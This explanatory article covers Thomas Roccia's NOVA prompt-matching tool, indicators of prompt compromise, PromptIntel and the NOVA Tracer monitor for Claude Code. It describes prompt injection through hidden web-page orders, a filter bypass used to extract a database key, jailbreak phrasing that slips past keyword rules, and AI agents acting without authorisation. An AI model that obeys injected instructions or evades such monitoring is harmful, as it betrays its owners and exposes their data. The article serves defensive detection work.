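Roccia first approached AI as a tool for analysts. At a SANS summit in 2024, he and Roberto Rodriguez, a fellow Microsoft researcher, spoke about using large language models (LLMs) in threat intelligence. An LLM is an AI model trained on text that produces text or code in reply to a prompt, the text a user or program gives it.

The two also taught a course together. DEF CON's *Blue Team Arsenal* describes the two-day version they offered in Las Vegas that August, in which students wrote Python tools to collect and analyse threat data, then added AI to them. One lesson covered retrieval-augmented generation, where a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Another covered AI agents, which are models that can use tools to take actions. Black Hat's *Blue Team Arsenal* describes a four-day version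 that also covers handling malware. Roccia's profile calls it the first advanced course to combine generative AI with threat intelligence, but this would be hard to check.

In *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, O'Connor (2026) traces NOVA to around 2024, when Roccia was reading OpenAI's early reports on attackers who misused its GPT models. He wanted to search records of prompts the way analysts search files, but YARA was built for files.

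In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming* (2025), Roccia discussed similar cases involving Anthropic's model Claude, including influence operations, recruitment fraud and malware development. He complained that reports of such cases contained few detailed indicators. Defenders could search for the addresses in his Emotet post, but they had nothing comparable to look for when a report said only that someone had used a chatbot to write malware. AI companies have a reason to withhold prompts, though, because other attackers could copy them. Roccia had already faced that problem with the code in the Unprotect Project.

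### Indicators of prompt compromise

Roccia calls the missing evidence an indicator of prompt compromise (IoPC), a pattern in prompts that suggests someone is exploiting or misusing a model. Roccia (2025) sorted IoPCs into four categories in *Generative AI Breaches*, his slides for that May's AusCERT conference. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* explains the categories more fully. The examples in this table are invented.

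| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | Attempts to override the model's instructions | A web page with hidden orders for any AI model that reads it |
| Abuse of legitimate functions | Ordinary abilities put to harmful use | A request for a hundred fake product reviews |
| Suspicious prompt patterns | Wording or structure that recurs across prompts | The same odd template from twenty new accounts |
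| Abnormal outputs | Replies that suggest something has gone wrong | A customer service bot that prints a password |

The hidden instructions on the web page are a prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model obey an attacker instead of its owner. Roccia prefers the broader term "adversarial prompt", because someone who asks a model for fake reviews is not injecting anything. He also doubts the value of "PromptWare", a label some researchers use, because a prompt is not software in the usual sense.

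The categories overlap, and abnormal outputs do not quite fit his definition because they appear in the reply, not the prompt. Defenders should still track them, since a strange reply may be the first sign of trouble. Recurring patterns are the closest to traditional threat intelligence because a shared template might connect twenty accounts to one operator. But unrelated people also share templates, so an analyst should be as cautious about attributing a match as about attributing a copy of Cobalt Strike.

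### Investigating a breach of an AI system

Roccia opened his AusCERT talk with an imaginary breach in January 2028. A company's prompt log shows an unexpected request to another program. Someone has used a prompt to get past a filter and obtain the key to a live database, and 500,000 records are gone. Roccia put only question marks under "Response".

He also gave real examples, including a flaw that researchers reported in 2024 in Vanna.AI, a tool that answers plain-language questions about a database. When the tool was drawing a chart, text from a user's prompt could reach a function that runs code.

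For the response, he listed seven things to check and cited a method from Amazon Web Services. Investigators check whether anyone has:

- misused the application's access permissions
- changed servers or other infrastructure
- altered the AI models
- read or changed stored data
- sent inputs containing prompt injection or malware
- reached or tampered with private data
- been able to make the application act on a user's behalf

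In the imaginary breach, the log already points to an input, so the team would probably start by finding the prompt and the account that sent it, then check the database to see which records the intruder took. The last item on the list matters most for preventing a repeat, because a model that answers questions may not need a database key.

These checks mainly help with identification, the second of the six phases Roccia had taught at ENISA. They work only if the company has kept its prompts. dogesec, a threat intelligence company that credits Roccia with introducing the IoPC, points out that organisations rarely log prompts as thoroughly as other security data.

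### How NOVA matches a prompt

A NOVA rule looks much like a YARA rule, but fr0gger, in *NOVA*, the project's own description, lists three ways of matching.

The simplest method is keyword matching. The rule contains exact text or a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes several variants of a text, and NOVA searches the prompt for a match. According to skill-veil, a separate project that reads NOVA rules, keyword matching ignores capitalization unless the rule's author chooses otherwise.

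NOVA can also compare meanings. The author writes a phrase, and a small AI model converts both the phrase and the prompt into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. NOVA then calculates how closely the two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real lists have hundreds of numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The author sets the score at which the phrase counts as a match. skill-veil gives 0.1 as a typical broad setting, 0.35 as balanced and 0.9 as strict.

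Finally, the author can write a question about the prompt in ordinary language and have an LLM answer it. The rule sets how confident the LLM must be for its answer to count.

The rule's condition combines the results with "and", "or" and "not", or requires a certain number of matches. The methods differ greatly in speed. Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*, the guide to a later tool built on NOVA, gives times of about one millisecond for a keyword check, about 50 for a comparison of meaning, and 500 to 2,000 for an LLM's judgement. A company with millions of prompts a day would have good reason to use the LLM only for doubtful cases.

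### One rule and three prompts

Suppose that a shop has a chatbot and wants to know when customers try to get the discount code it gives its staff. A simple rule could use keywords alone:

```
rule StaffDiscount_Example
{
    meta:
        description = "Requests for the staff discount code"

    keywords:
        $staff = "staff"
        $code = "discount code"

    condition:
        keywords.$staff and keywords.$code
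}
```

The rule flags a prompt only if it contains both pieces of text.

| Prompt | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't work here, but what is the staff discount code?" | Flagged | Yes |
| "My staff discount code has expired. Who can renew it?" | Flagged | No, a false alarm |
| "Which voucher do your employees use at the checkout?" | Not flagged | No, a miss |

The shop could add the phrase "asking for the employee discount" and flag any prompt close to it in meaning. That would probably catch the question about vouchers, but it would still falsely flag the employee with the expired code, who is also writing about an employee discount. An LLM would have a better chance of telling the two apart if it were asked whether the writer is trying to get a code they are not entitled to. It could still be wrong, because the person asking about vouchers may be a new employee.

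A NOVA rule whose condition joins the methods with "or" catches more prompts, but also raises more false alarms, than one that joins them with "and". dogesec argues that NOVA's rules still work when someone rewords a prompt, but its example requires a particular keyword before the other methods count, so a rewording that doesn't match the keyword would get past the rule.

### How well it works

There seems to be no published measurement of NOVA's accuracy. The project's description has no figures and includes a warning that NOVA is a beta version with bugs and unfinished features.

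The nearest evidence comes from a different tool. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) tested keyword rules for prompts on 50 harmful requests that the rules' author had never seen, and the rules caught none. They looked for phrases used in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, while the requests were in plain language. The paper recommends adding a check on meaning. This supports Roccia's decision to include one, but it doesn't show how well his works.

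False alarms may be the harder problem. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 prompts are malicious, and that a rule catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. An analyst would get 90 real alerts and 999 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be real. In his AusCERT slides, Roccia has an analyst review whatever NOVA flags. That is sensible, but the workload depends on the false-alarm rate, which nobody seems to have measured.

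NOVA's award at the SANS hackathon doesn't settle the matter either. O'Connor says it won the community prize, which *About the Challenge* lists at $1,500, below the two grand prizes of $3,500. The judging criteria included originality, code quality and practical value, but not detection accuracy. The project was also very new; ecosyste.ms' *NOVA* dates its public code to 8 March 2025, a week before the deadline.

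Version 0.1.4 followed on 13 April, according to PyPI (2025), the public index of Python software. In July, O'Connor reported that Roccia planned an update around the Black Hat conference, but there seems to be no public record of its release. Version 0.1.4 was still the newest package on PyPI in May 2026.

### PromptIntel and NOVA Tracer

Roccia spent much of the time in between working on tools around NOVA. The project's GitHub page, Nova Hunting, also lists Proximity, a scanner for the connections between AI agents and their tools, and a public collection of rules. Proximity had 274 bookmarks there and NOVA had 88, so developers may be more worried about agents than about chat.

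PromptIntel is a public database of adversarial prompts. Darby MacLellan (2025), in *CTI Session*, called it "brand new" at the end of October 2025. Like Unprotect, it accepts contributions and stores each example with a way to detect it. One early record, reproduced by dogesec, contains a prompt requesting code that would let an outsider run commands on a computer. The record includes a NOVA rule and the fingerprints of six related malware files, so a defender can search both prompts and disks. However, the threat is rated medium in the record but high in its NOVA rule, and no user had yet reviewed the record. These are reasons to check such records before importing them.

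Other companies have begun to use the database. Filigran offers a connector that brings PromptIntel's prompts and NOVA rules into OpenCTI, a platform where analysts store and share threat intelligence.

Around the start of 2026, Roccia published NOVA Tracer, which monitors Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Tracer starts a log when a session begins. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, Tracer checks the action and blocks it if it looks destructive. After the agent reads a file or web page, Tracer uses more than 20 rules to scan the text for prompt injection. When the session ends, it produces a report with a timeline of everything the agent did.

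Tracer can block a dangerous command, but it can only warn about an injection, because its scan runs after the agent has read the text. The warning goes to the same model that has just read the attacker's instructions, so it helps only if the model acts on it. The log may be more dependable, since it gives investigators a record even when the warning fails.

### Prompts out of context

All of this assumes that a prompt can reveal what its writer intends. Zoldjalali (2026), in *A New Security Challenge*, objects that prompts are ambiguous on their own, and that nearly identical ones can mean different things depending on who sends them and what happens next. In one example, a senior manager moves an employee to an urgent project, and the employee suddenly starts using AI far more, with unfamiliar documents and new data sources. This looks like theft to anyone who doesn't know about the move.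 Zoldjalali works for Darktrace, which sells a product that supplies this kind of context, but the objection is sound, and it also applies to the employee with the expired discount code.

Roccia largely agrees. In the July 2026 discussion with O'Connor, he said that a single command from an agent may look suspicious but be harmless, or the reverse, so a detector has to consider the whole session. The two compared this to the security software on company computers, which shows an analyst the chain of events behind an alert.

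This goes further than his published tools do. Tracer records the whole session, but according to the guide, its rules check one command or one piece of text at a time. Even with the full session, an analyst couldn't clear Zoldjalali's employee, because the manager's instructions came through a separate channel. The analyst would have to look at the company's messages or ask the manager.

### The system around the model

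Roccia thinks that when AI is used in security, the model matters less than the prompts, tools, memory and workflow around it, which together are often called a harness. An LLM can scan a network or take apart a malware sample only when it is connected to the right tools.

He has held this view since at least 2025. In November of that year, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to run almost an entire intrusion, and Roccia (2025) called the case "interesting but not really new". In 2026, he and O'Connor made the same argument about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, saying that attackers could already do what it does by building a good system around older models.

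That is a fair point about skilled attackers. But O'Connor also acknowledges that Mythos needs much less engineering to get the same results. A better model could therefore enable many new attackers who could never have built the system themselves, even if it doesn't add a new kind of attack.

The argument shaped their response to a US export order in June 2026, which led Anthropic to take Mythos and Fable, another of its models, offline worldwide for almost three weeks. Both men thought the order probably hurt defenders more than attackers, who had other models to use. Roccia also complained that Fable's safeguards blocked legitimate security work. He advised companies to find out which AI systems their staff actually use, and to offer approved models through managed services so that people have less reason to use their own accounts.

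Roccia also wants people to stay involved in sensitive work such as judging alerts, at least for now, because he thinks AI is an excellent assistant that still invents facts and takes actions nobody authorised. The rule in his article with O'Connor is "AI suggests, the human decides, automation performs". Tracer fits this rule reasonably well when it blocks destructive commands, since a person decided in advance what to block. It is harder to decide in advance how to judge an unfamiliar alert, and O'Connor warns that AI can produce polished output faster than a team can review it.

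Poor output also makes review difficult. Roccia (2026) argued in *Your AI threat intelligence is broken. Here is what works*, an October talk in Melbourne, that most AI systems for threat intelligence write long summaries that miss the context and do not lead to a decision. He proposed systems that produce structured intelligence instead.
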